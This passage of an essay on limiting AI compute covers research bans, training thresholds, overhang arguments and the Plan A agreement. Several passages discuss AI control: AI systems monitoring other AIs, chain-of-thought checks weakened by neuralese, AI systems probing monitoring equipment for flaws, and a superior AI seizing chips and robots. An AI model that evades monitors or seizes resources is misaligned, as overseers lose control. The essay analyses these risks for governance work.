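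The research rules would cover better ways of training general-purpose systems, methods for spreading a training run across many small clusters, and advances in AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research could continue under supervision and which would be banned. The ban would also apply to funding, teaching and publishing the forbidden research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

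To monitor research on algorithms, Scher and colleagues would have officials interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and reward whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models, a group small enough to follow. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to notice a large secret project that needs many researchers and chips. They are less confident about detecting a handful of people pursuing an unusual approach on ordinary computers, which is also the kind of project most likely to make a compute limit irrelevant.

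The ban on research could do a lot of harm to science. The drafters call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and admit that the ban might have to be fairly broad within AI. They hope to spare other fields, but the line between a general method and an application is hard to draw. Google's researchers first tested the Transformer on machine translation, which would have looked like an application at the time. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is an uneasy precedent. It made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and the courts have never settled whether that rule is compatible with free speech.

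Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that governments could abuse the powers that let them track researchers and inspect training runs. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence built with present methods could kill everyone. A reader who finds that unlikely has much less reason to accept the drawbacks.

### Ways around a training threshold

The thresholds now in law are far less ambitious. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, signed in 2025, uses 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers that train a model above that threshold must report critical safety incidents, and the largest must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks.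 Neither law limits how large a model a developer may train if it meets these obligations.

Erosion still matters for these laws because a model that would once have triggered the duties can later be trained with compute below the threshold. Developers can also get more out of a model without a larger training run.

One way to get more from a model trained under a compute limit is to spend more compute on inference. A reasoning model can do better by working on a problem for longer or trying it many times. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold could therefore match models above it. The size of this effect depends on how much inference compute it takes to make up for less training compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a simple hypothesis from earlier work, in which halving training compute and doubling inference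 compute leaves performance unchanged. If that held over a wide range, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁶ by using 100 times as much inference compute on each task.

Inference compute probably cannot replace training compute to that extent with every method. Many techniques stop helping at some point, however much inference compute a developer adds, and in early 2025 this was the main reason inference had not made training thresholds useless. The extra inference also needs chips. Barnett notes that if dangerous performance takes a great deal of inference, only large clusters could supply it, and governments would already be monitoring those. A limit on total chips therefore deals with the use of extra inference better than a limit on training runs does.

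Regulators could also change what they measure. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping a high threshold for most models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models that developers have trained further to make good use of inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. This sum is a sensible index of capability, and the two weights should be equal if the one-for-one exchange is right. It is awkward as a legal test, though, because regulators can't know at training time how much inference compute users will later give a model.

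Distillation can also weaken a compute limit, because the small model's training run may fall far below the threshold even though its abilities come from a larger model trained far above it. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that, for models with up to 14 billion adjustable numbers, distillation usually works better than reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and costs much less. However, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) describes a "capacity gap", where a stronger teacher model can produce a worse student because the student is too small to learn from it.

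Distillation can't supply dangerous abilities if governments impose a compute limit before anyone has trained a model that has them. If the limit comes later, anyone who can use such a model may be able to train a smaller one to do much of what it does.

### Who reaches dangerous capabilities first

Algorithmic improvement may be less alarming than it looks from the table. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of falling training costs. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so more people could do it. They call this the access effect. The same improvements also let the biggest spenders train better models than before, which they call the performance effect. They conclude that by the time a small group can reproduce a dangerous capability,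 the leading developers have usually had it for a while and have moved on to something stronger.

Suppose three developers can afford training runs of 10²⁶, 10²⁴ and 10²² FLOP, and algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year. The largest developer can reach a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today after 2.1 years, the middle one after 6.3 years and the smallest after 10.5 years. The largest therefore leads the middle one by about four years. If efficiency improves 10x a year, the lead is two years, and at 60x a year it is just over one.

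Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, use "critical period" to mean the time before a capability spreads. Developers can use this period to test their models, warn governments and build defences, such as by using the stronger model to find and fix security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Governments might lengthen the period by denying compute to irresponsible developers. Under this approach, controls delay the spread of a capability so that people can prepare, and don't have to prevent it permanently.

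If a uniform limit stops anyone from exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest developer in the example also has to wait 6.3 years, and reaches the capability at the same time as the middle one. Nobody has the capability during the four years when only the largest developer would otherwise have had it, but there is also no leader to give warning before other developers reach it. In practice, the limit would make less difference than this, because large developers would keep some algorithms private and could run many more copies of their models.

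The safer arrangement depends on the danger. For cyberattacks, it may help a good deal if a responsible developer reaches a dangerous capability first. Pilz and colleagues accept that relying on this lead fails where attack is much easier than defence. For example, a better model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a worse one. Relying on a lead also fails if models above some level of capability are uncontrollable, because the leader can't safely use its own model for defence and may cause the catastrophe by being the first to build one. Leads also shrink when extra compute stops bringing useful gains, and disappear when a leader publishes its model or a thief steals it.

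In those cases Pilz and colleagues come close to Barnett's position. They suggest that governments may need to restrict the development of such models, perhaps with moratoria on particular areas of research. They also expect a long pause to become harder to maintain as more people become able to break it, and they doubt that even global coordination and strict oversight of compute would give full control.

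## The view that restricting compute now makes later progress faster and riskier

Compute limits may not last, because governments can repeal them, courts can strike them down and developers can find ways around them. Some critics think the main danger comes when the limits no longer constrain developers. By then, chips will be cheaper and algorithms better, so developers could jump to systems far more powerful than any they have experience with. Researchers use the term "overhang" for the capability that developers could quickly gain this way.

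### Belrose's argument against a pause

The AI researcher Nora Belrose set out this view in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She argues that alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, advances by trial and error. Researchers build a system, correct its misbehavior and use what they learn in the next one. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, the best at the time, and she thought developers could already align GPT-4 fairly well. Before 2020 researchers had no general-purpose system to study, and in her view they achieved very little by theory alone.

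If capabilities rise gradually, each system is only a little stronger than the last, so researchers can use well-tested older systems to help check the new one. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in capabilities. She considers such jumps unlikely by default because adding training compute brings diminishing returns, but she worries that a pause would cause one.

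Belrose assumes that a realistic pause would hold back software but not hardware, since graphics chips have many uses outside AI. If hardware performance per dollar keeps doubling every 2.5 years, it will rise 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Existing models would improve somewhat during the pause, because they do better with more inference compute. Once the pause ended, developers could also use the cheaper hardware for training. She expects the pause to end hastily, because countries that had not paused would be catching up and governments would come under pressure to lift the restriction before they lost their lead.

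Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises the argument that a pause merely replaces gradual progress with sudden progress. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly thinks that nonproliferation makes shocks more sudden when they come.

Part of Belrose's case has weakened since 2023. A cap imposed now would let researchers study much stronger models than GPT-4, though they would still have no experience of whatever came after the cap.

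### A three-year cap

Suppose a government caps the compute per training run for three years, while the compute a leading developer could afford for one run grows 4x a year. When the cap ends, the developer can train a model with 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much compute as its last one. Without the cap, it would first have trained models with about 4 and 16 times as much.

The 4x rate is a reasonable round number. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computing power of leading training systems has grown about 3.55x a year, which gives 45-fold over three years, while Epoch AI's figure of 5x gives 125-fold. But both rates include rising spending, and cheaper chips alone would yield only a 2.3-fold gain at Belrose's rate, or 3.3-fold at the 49 percent a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. To make the 64-fold jump, the developer would have to spend about 20 times as much on its first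 run after the cap as on its last run before it, without having seen how much revenue models of intermediate size would bring in.

A commenter on the forum post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* calculates a jump of about 32,000-fold by multiplying 64 for hardware, 64 for algorithms and 8 for spending. The hardware figure assumes that Nvidia releases three generations of graphics cards in three years, each four times as fast as the last. But the commenter models each generation on the step from the 3090 to the 4090, which took two years.

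The calculation also assumes that no algorithmic gains are used until the cap ends. If research continued, developers would use better algorithms in their permitted runs as they found them, so most of those gains would already be in the models when the cap ended. Lifting it would then allow a 64-fold increase in compute. In this example, if algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute normally grows 12x a year, so a 64-fold jump equals about 1.7 years of ordinary progress. Scale-dependent improvements are an exception, because developers could not get their full benefit until they were allowed large runs again.

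### What accumulates under different restrictions

The overhang argument applies best when the law caps training runs but factories keep making chips. Companies can then keep buying chips for experiments and for serving users, and move them to a large training run as soon as the law allows.

A cap on chip production leaves developers much less to exploit when it is lifted. Chip designs may improve and investors may save their money during the cap, but developers would still have to wait for new chip factories and data centres, so compute would take years to recover. While the cap was in force, developers would also have been free to use any better algorithm in the largest run their chips could support.

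If governments halt research but leave hardware alone, chips accumulate faster than good ways to use them. Researchers who resumed work would have far more compute for experiments than they had before the halt, and might quickly make several years' worth of discoveries. Anyone who secretly ignored the halt would have the same advantage. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario includes an overhang of this kind.

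Old computers could have played much better chess with modern software. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a forum user called hippke tested how well Stockfish 8, a modern chess program, would play at the speeds of old computers. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating at the speed of an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. Hippke estimated that the improvement in software was equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute.

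A second test, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), used direct measurements of how fast old processors run Stockfish. It moved the date from 1994 to 1997, still about nine years before the PC programs of the time reached that level. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) found that, in short games, the 2013 version of Stockfish needed about 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version. This implies an efficiency gain of about 1.5x a year, half the working figure for language models.

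These tests measure what old hardware could have done with later software, so they give an upper bound on any rebound. A programmer in 1994 would still have had to discover the methods Stockfish uses, and Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of games on modern machines. Hippke also found that chess programs based on neural networks, which are closer to today's AI models, lose more of their strength on slow hardware.

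### Whether developers catch up

Zach Stein-Perlman argues in *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) that a compute limit leads to rapid progress later only if two conditions hold. First, the limit must end suddenly or developers must suddenly evade it. Second, developers must then be able to largely catch up with where they would have been without the limit. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, published the piece.

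Stein-Perlman compares two simple models. In the catch-up model, what developers could achieve without the cap keeps rising while the cap is in place, and they jump to that level when it ends. In the resume model, they continue at the old rate from where they stopped, so a three-year cap delays every later system by three years. In the example above, the catch-up model gives a 64-fold jump and the resume model gives none. Stein-Perlman thinks the real outcome would fall somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

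If algorithms improved 3x a year, a training run in 2018 of the same size as GPT-4's in 2022 would have had about an eightieth of the effective compute. Researchers working under a cap could still find many of these algorithmic improvements, but they would not gain experience with larger runs. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10²⁸ FLOP to go better if the developer did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, attract staff and investors, and speed up research. A cap interrupts all of this, which makes full catch-up less likely.

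Restricting compute may also slow investment in chips. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause would reduce demand for almost everything AI developers need, including chips, chip factories, software tools and trained people. Many of these investments have to happen in sequence, so developers could not quickly make up for three missed years. Critics in the comments reply that Nvidia also sells to gamers, and that people would keep running existing models.

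How far demand for chips falls depends on what governments restrict. Final training runs use only a small share of research compute, so capping them would directly remove little demand. A cap could also reduce demand indirectly, because companies buy chips expecting to train larger models. Halting research would reduce demand much more, because it would stop the experiments too.

How a limit ends matters as much as how long it lasts. It could expire on a fixed date, be struck down in court, or be lifted after a rival's success alarms the government, which Stein-Perlman calls a "Sputnik moment". If the limit holds, the overhang does no harm, because nobody can use it. In a reply to Belrose, Stein-Perlman says that a limit set slightly below a dangerous level might last until better algorithms and more inference compute let developers pass that level. There would then be no rebound, but the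 limit would have failed in the way Barnett describes in *The Closing Window*.

If progress rebounds after a two-year standstill, researchers would have less time with intermediate systems than if the same progress had been spread over those two years. Stein-Perlman thinks such time is most valuable near the end, when models are strong enough to help with safety research and people know better what dangerous systems look like. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* accepts this for the sake of argument. It argues that if the last stage would take only about two years without a pause, safety researchers would lose much time only if developers used up the overhang within months, which is unlikely because so many inputs would have to recover first.

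This reply works well for a cap on chip production and for a long pause that shrinks the whole industry. It is less reassuring for a cap on training runs alone, because the chips would already be installed and a large run takes weeks or months.

### Pressure to become more efficient

A cap might also change which algorithms researchers look for. In the discussion of Stein-Perlman's essay, one critic argued that developers whose compute is growing fast look for methods that make good use of the next, larger run. If they expected no more compute for years, they would have a stronger reason to look for fundamentally more efficient methods. Some of those methods might also work at large scale, so when the cap ended, developers could have better algorithms than they would have had without it, along with access to more chips. This goes further than Belrose's argument, because it implies that developers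 could overshoot the old trend.

Stein-Perlman doubts this because he finds it implausible that developers make much less algorithmic progress than they could. He also doubts that lack of money limits their algorithmic research, and thinks staff who work on larger training runs could not easily switch to it. Some improvements become possible or worthwhile only at large scale, so a cap would put those out of reach.

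The critic answered that developers do pursue efficiency, but prefer small improvements that are likely to work over large ones that would probably fail. One example was the slow move to less precise numbers, which let a chip do more operations per second. Developers have since moved in that direction without a cap. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would roughly double the operations available for a training run. This is mild evidence for Stein-Perlman's view that a large and obvious saving does not stay unused for long, but it is little evidence about methods that nobody has tried. He was not very confident, and said that contrary opinions from people at the major laboratories would change his mind.

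### Historical cases

If progress usually rebounds after a pause, other technologies should show it. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of technological progress and the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries on the cost and production of technologies. He looked for a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back towards the trend as better inputs became available. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

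The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Once record-breaking cars used jets, speeds rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the old trend. Few people spent much money on the record, and Heninger suspects that someone would have built a jet car sooner if more had been at stake.

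Progress in optical cables fits the pattern better on a graph, because it paused and then returned fully to trend. But the pause came from the technology, since the next generation of cables needed three advances at once. Progress in particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast periods, as old designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them. Neither case shows what happens when a government lifts a restriction.

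Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, looks more relevant because industrial methods kept improving during the ban. Heninger could not find comparable production costs from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which gives no sign that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

A reader then suggested the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the leading naval powers limited their fleets until 1936. Heninger found figures suggesting unusually fast growth afterwards in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in the other great powers' navies. A naval history blogger persuaded him not to trust the data, which mixed warships with auxiliary vessels and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. Even without the treaty, the United States would have built many ships for a war with Japan.

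Heninger concludes that overhang is uncommon, and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause. The evidence for this is weaker than several hundred graphs might suggest, because most of the technologies never had a pause with an outside cause and so can't show what follows one. In the clearest case where an outside event stopped progress while the main input improved, rapid growth did follow.

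His explanations are more useful than the count. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974 American scientists agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genetic material from different sources, and a year later they replaced it with strict guidelines. A ban also tends to drive away investors and, more slowly, skilled people. If the restricted industry is a major customer for some input, that input improves more slowly too. This would apply to AI, because its developers are among the main buyers of advanced chips, but not to fast cars, which were a negligible part of the market for jet engines.

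One reader objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, while progress in AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper even if frontier training stops. The objection is fair for a cap on training runs, because the AI industry would remain active and keep buying chips. A ban on most AI development would be more like Heninger's cases.

### A ceiling that rises every year

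Stein-Perlman recommends deciding in advance what follows a ceiling, and suggests a ceiling that rises gradually. Cleo Nardo had already proposed in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (2023) that the largest permitted training run grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until 2050. That is 58 percent a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Nardo meant this as a shared goal, like the target of keeping global warming below 2°C, and did not specify how to reach it.

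The ceiling, L, starts at 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022:

log₁₀ L = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

The ceiling reaches 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 and 10²⁶ in 2032. Training runs were then growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so growth that would have taken ten years would take 25 under the ceiling. GPT-4 was already above the ceiling when Nardo published the proposal, which would have prevented OpenAI from releasing it until March 2029. Nardo chose the earlier starting date so that nobody could gain a higher ceiling by delaying negotiations. A reader replied that developers without a model like GPT-4 would be reluctant to accept years of second-class status. The largest runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, so adopting the original schedule today would rule out new runs of that size for about six years.

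A rising ceiling prevents an overhang only if it keeps up with hardware. Nardo finds that the ceiling rises slightly faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But the number of chips is growing too. If global AI computing capacity keeps growing about 3.3x a year, the gap between what the chips could support and what the ceiling allows doubles roughly every year. After five years it would be nearly 40 times as large as at the start, and anyone who broke the rule could use the extra capacity.

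Better algorithms create a further difficulty because Nardo's proposal caps effective compute. If an innovation makes training ten times as efficient, a run that uses it counts as ten times as large. If algorithms improve 3x a year, the physical compute allowed has to fall by about 47 percent a year, even as chips accumulate. If a regulator ignored algorithms and let physical compute rise 58 percent a year, effective compute would grow 4.7x a year, which is more than half its recent pace of 15x on a logarithmic scale.

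Governments could also use a rising ceiling to end a cap that already exists. Belrose argues that a gradual exit cannot fully solve the problem, because the compute available for training would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. This is true if developers are to return to the old trend. After the three-year cap in the example, permitted compute would have to grow by

4 × 64^(1/n)

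a year to catch up in n years. That is 16x a year for a three-year exit, 8x for six years and about 6x for ten. A government could instead let the ceiling rise at the old rate of 4x and accept that developers would stay three years behind. There would be no acceleration, but the government would have to keep enforcing the ceiling for as long as developers could afford to exceed it.

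## Which input to hold back: software or hardware

Governments that let AI advance at a controlled pace also have to decide whether that progress should come mainly from more chips or from better algorithms. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project recommended adding chips and slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this would make a breakdown of the agreement far more dangerous, and leans towards freezing the chip supply instead.

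### How Plan A works

Plan A makes its recommendation through a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan would slow software much more than hardware, although Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the advice as "slow everything down".

Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote small parts of the plan, explains how it would do so. The two governments take joint control of the few companies that design and make AI chips. Most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and the governments then use sales records to trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would find 98.5 percent. The chips they find and all new ones go to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other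 is doing.

Companies keep training and selling models in those data centres, below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. By 2035 the ceiling has reached the level of top human experts, and it stays there until 2040 while huge numbers of AI systems work on alignment. Because these systems may not be trustworthy, they run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. The plan limits the delay to about ten years partly because its authors expect any such agreement to break down eventually.

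Most of the progress comes from larger training runs. In a supplement to the plan, which Forethought quotes, the world's stock of AI compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (5x) a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. The 5x rate is faster than the 3.3x a year that Epoch AI measured in 2026.

The plan treats algorithms very differently, requiring companies to publish their research and having an international consortium decide which methods are too dangerous to use. The AI Futures Project expects the publication rule to slow progress, since a company that must give each discovery to its competitors has less reason to fund research. Romeo Dean, one of the plan's authors, has since accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators. Some algorithmic progress would continue anyway, because researchers probably can't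 solve alignment without it.

One reader of the announcement wanted secrecy instead of this openness, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods. The reader argued that otherwise someone will probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a dangerous system on modest hardware. The reply was that secrecy would also keep the public from judging whether AI systems are safe. Another reader pointed out that if only the US and Chinese governments had such an algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing. Neither answer removes the original worry, because controlling chips while publishing ideas works only as long as dangerous systems need a lot of chips.

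### Why more hardware might be safer than better software

Governments can count chips and switch them off again, but they can't do either with ideas.

Advances in hardware also help secret projects less than advances in software do. A secret project gains nothing from a new chip installed in a licensed data centre elsewhere, but it can use a new algorithm as soon as someone on the project learns it. The plan includes a model of a secret Chinese project with the computing power of about 500,000 H100s. In the scenario, there are about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are doing AI research, so the project would have about 1/200 of the lawful research compute. Between 2030 and 2033, that share would shrink about another hundredfold. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a project running on hidden chips would need more than ten years to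 start an intelligence explosion.

If 16 H100s can perform 10²² operations in a week, 500,000 can perform about 3 × 10²⁶, so the project could still finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over three weeks. It would be short of chips for experiments, and so slow to find better algorithms by itself, but it could read everything lawful researchers published. The AI Futures Project says that limiting this leakage is one of its main reasons for wanting progress to come from chips.

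The remaining advantage is that a developer with plenty of chips can use a much larger model that still reasons in words. Many current models work through a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought, which a human or another AI system can check for signs of deception. A developer could instead let a model carry its reasoning forward as internal numbers, which researchers call neuralese. This might make a small model more capable, but people couldn't simply read its reasoning. Forethought agrees that being able to avoid neuralese is a big advantage. It matters most during the pause at expert level, when safety depends on people catching an AI system that tries to cheat, though written steps help with that only if they reflect what the model is actually doing.

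All of this assumes that governments can hold algorithms back. A sceptical reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and imagined how it might fail. An Indian company publishes a paper about a training dataset that made its model smoother to use. Academics begin to suspect that the model has also become smarter, and complain that the paper is too vague to reconstruct the method. By the time American officials raise this with their Indian counterparts, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. Nothing terrible has happened, so nobody wants a diplomatic fight about it.

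That number is a guess, but it shows how much depends on enforcement. If algorithms normally improve 3x a year and regulators halved the pace, ten years would bring five years' worth of normal progress, a 243-fold gain in efficiency. Companies would have that gain on top of all the extra chips.

### What happens if the agreement breaks down

Chips build up while the two governments hold software back, and Forethought compares this extra compute to dry tinder. In its analogy, a city has halted a fire outside its gates and builds large wooden structures all around to study the fire safely. The fire represents a software intelligence explosion, and if it gets loose, it spreads much faster than it would have before the city built the structures.

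The calculation is short. Let K be the factor by which the stock of compute has grown since 2030, and suppose that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion 5x faster. The total speed-up is then

S = 5^(log₁₀ K)

Forethought assumes compute will grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. In 2033, S is 5 × 5 = 25, so an explosion that would have taken a year takes about two weeks. In 2040, K is 10,000 and S is 5⁴ = 625, which Forethought rounds to 600, so the same explosion takes less than a day.

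The growth figures agree with Plan A's own supplement. Three years at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year come to 2.1, or 126-fold growth by the start of 2033. One more year at 0.7 and six years at 0.2, the middle of the later range, add 1.9, or 79-fold. The total by 2040 is 4.0 orders of magnitude, which matches Forethought's figure. Growth at the bottom of the later range would bring the total to 3.4 and make the explosion about 240x faster, while growth at the top would bring it to 4.6 and make the explosion about 1,600x faster.

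The factor of 5 comes from the AI Futures Project's modelling of a tenfold cut in compute. The project's best guess is now 6, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. The table shows how much the factor matters, with brackets giving the length of an explosion that would otherwise take a year.

| Speed-up per tenfold increase in compute | Breakdown in 2033 | Breakdown in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5x | 12x (30 days) | 150x (2.4 days) |
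| 5x | 25x (15 days) | 625x (14 hours) |
| 6x | 36x (10 days) | 1,300x (7 hours) |
| 8x | 64x (6 days) | 4,100x (2 hours) |

I would not take the hours in the last column literally.

A year may not shrink to hours, because researchers estimated the ratio for one tenfold change and it may not hold across four. Some research steps also have to happen in sequence, however many chips a developer owns. But the argument doesn't depend on a reduction that large. Even in the mildest case in the table, a year shrinks to a month by 2033, which leaves governments very little time to react.

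Developers would also have a backlog of better algorithms to find, some of them already published. Under Plan A, companies publish methods that the consortium then forbids, so anyone who broke the agreement could start with those. Forethought thinks a violator could gain from them almost instantly. That is probably too quick for methods nobody has tried in a large model, since a developer would still have to test them and train with them, but publication would at least save the time needed to discover them. Another reader worried that people could use published methods to make existing downloadable models dangerous without breaking into a licensed data centre.

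As chips spread during the 2030s, more companies and countries would also become able to carry out a very fast intelligence explosion. This could make the agreement less stable. If a single secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, each government would have a reason to go first, for fear that another was about to.

### Threatening to destroy a violator's data centres

The plan addresses this problem with mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and its chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted messages. China would put its data centres in Canada, and its chips would need messages from the United States. If either country broke the agreement, the other would stop the messages and destroy the data centres. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan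 A*, thezvi describes this as a version of Mutually Assured AI Malfunction, an earlier proposal in which states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage.

Forethought doubts that the other country would detect a violation in time. If detection takes several days, the intelligence explosion may already be over, or the violator may have copied its models and algorithms to another site. A government planning to cheat could first compromise the monitoring equipment, perhaps by having millions of expert-level AI systems search it for weaknesses. Forethought suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, but admits this is awkward because people strengthening the monitoring also need to study its weaknesses.

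The data centres also have to be destroyed quickly. A violator might have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips beforehand, and might fly in troops to defend the sites. Banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centres would help. The arrangement gets harder with more than two powers, because if Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. Neither country could then stop Europe without the other's help, and China and Europe together could start an intelligence explosion that the United States had no way to stop.

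Forethought worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each country from attacking. Here the same fear would discourage a country from punishing cheating. If the United States cheated, China would have to attack American data centres knowing that it would lose its own in return.

China would also come out of the exchange of attacks weaker relative to the United States. In the plan's 2040 scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent. Countries also keep some chips in storage where nobody can destroy them, in proportion to what they owned before the agreement. The United States has 80 percent of that stored compute and China has 8 percent. The attacks would therefore take China from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much.

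Destroying data centres would not be enough, either. A violator with working chip factories, and robots to build more of them, could soon replace what it had lost, so the plan also puts factories and robots in zones that the other side can destroy. By 2040 these factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. A president who had not negotiated the agreement, and was unsure how dangerous the violator's project was, would have to order their destruction within days or even hours. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems make the decision without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then lead to the destruction of much of the world's industry.

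These objections are serious, but deterrence doesn't require certainty. A government might decide not to cheat if it thought there was a one-in-three chance of losing most of its economy. Withholding the encrypted messages is also much easier to decide on than bombing, because it takes seconds and can be reversed. The threat is therefore most believable while the shutdown mechanism in the chips still works, and the plan depends heavily on inspectors being able to confirm that it does.

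### Freezing hardware and advancing through software

Forethought's alternative is to ban new AI chips and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better algorithms. If the agreement collapsed, developers would have no more compute than when it began, so an intelligence explosion would run much closer to its original speed. People would have more time to notice a violation and respond, and each government would have less to fear from a rival that moved first.

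The argument for starting with a hardware freeze is that it would be easier to reverse than Plan A. Nobody yet knows whether governments could reliably destroy data centres or find every secret project, or whether anyone could trust a model that reasons in neuralese. If the freeze turned out badly, governments could permit more chips, although building them would take a while. Reversing Plan A would require them to destroy data centres and factories worth enormous sums, and the owners would resist.

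This is a good argument about chips, but it overlooks the fact that governments can't undo an algorithmic discovery. Several years of software progress would make every existing chip more dangerous, including the hidden ones. A government that then switched to Plan A would start with a smaller margin of safety than if it had held algorithms back from the start. So each approach gives up something hard to get back, and the freeze looks better mainly if one expects the agreement to fail suddenly.

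The freeze would also make AI systems less readable, because developers with a fixed number of chips would have more reason to use neuralese. Forethought replies that people will have to learn to align such systems eventually. Under the freeze, developers would start with weaker systems that reason in words and use their help to develop neuralese safely. Plan A would give them much more capable readable systems for this task, but the stock of tinder would grow while they worked.

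### Secret projects under each approach

The other main cost of progress through software is that algorithms leak. Suppose a secret project has 1/200 of the lawful research compute, devotes the same share of it to training, and learns every new algorithm at once. With lawful compute frozen, it can match a lawful model when algorithms have become 200 times as efficient. That takes

log 200 / log 3 = 4.8 years

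if they improve 3x a year, and about 13 years if governments hold them to 1.5x. So even complete leakage would leave the project well behind, unless it improved the leaked algorithms faster than the agreement allowed. Under Plan A the gap would keep widening for as long as lawful compute grew.

Forethought suggests improving security and designing software for special chips that secret projects don't have. It would also favour algorithmic improvements that help more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM rose from about 6x at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 28x at 10¹⁷. A group that could only do small training runs would get little from stealing such a method. This is decent protection against a criminal group or a small company, but much weaker against a state with 500,000 hidden H100s,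 which could train at a scale where most such methods already help.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that even more severe restrictions on chips could give a secret project a larger advantage. A secret project with 100,000 graphics chips gains little advantage when the rest of the world has hundreds of millions. If governments had dismantled the chip supply chain, the same project might be the most powerful in the world. In his example, governments are still negotiating over restarting AI development in 2040, while the secret project has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times as efficient and is a few years from automating AI research.

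The reader who had proposed dismantling the supply chain was less worried. Chips wear out, perhaps after about five years of use, and a secret project would struggle to replace them. The reader thought spies had a more than 70 percent chance of discovering the project, and expected the great powers to bomb it if they had already destroyed their own chipmaking machines. There would also be less for a secret project to take over. Under Plan A, a superior AI system could seize a small part of the enormous legal stock of chips and connect it to existing robots and drones. Without them, it would have to build an industry from almost nothing, and others would probably notice.

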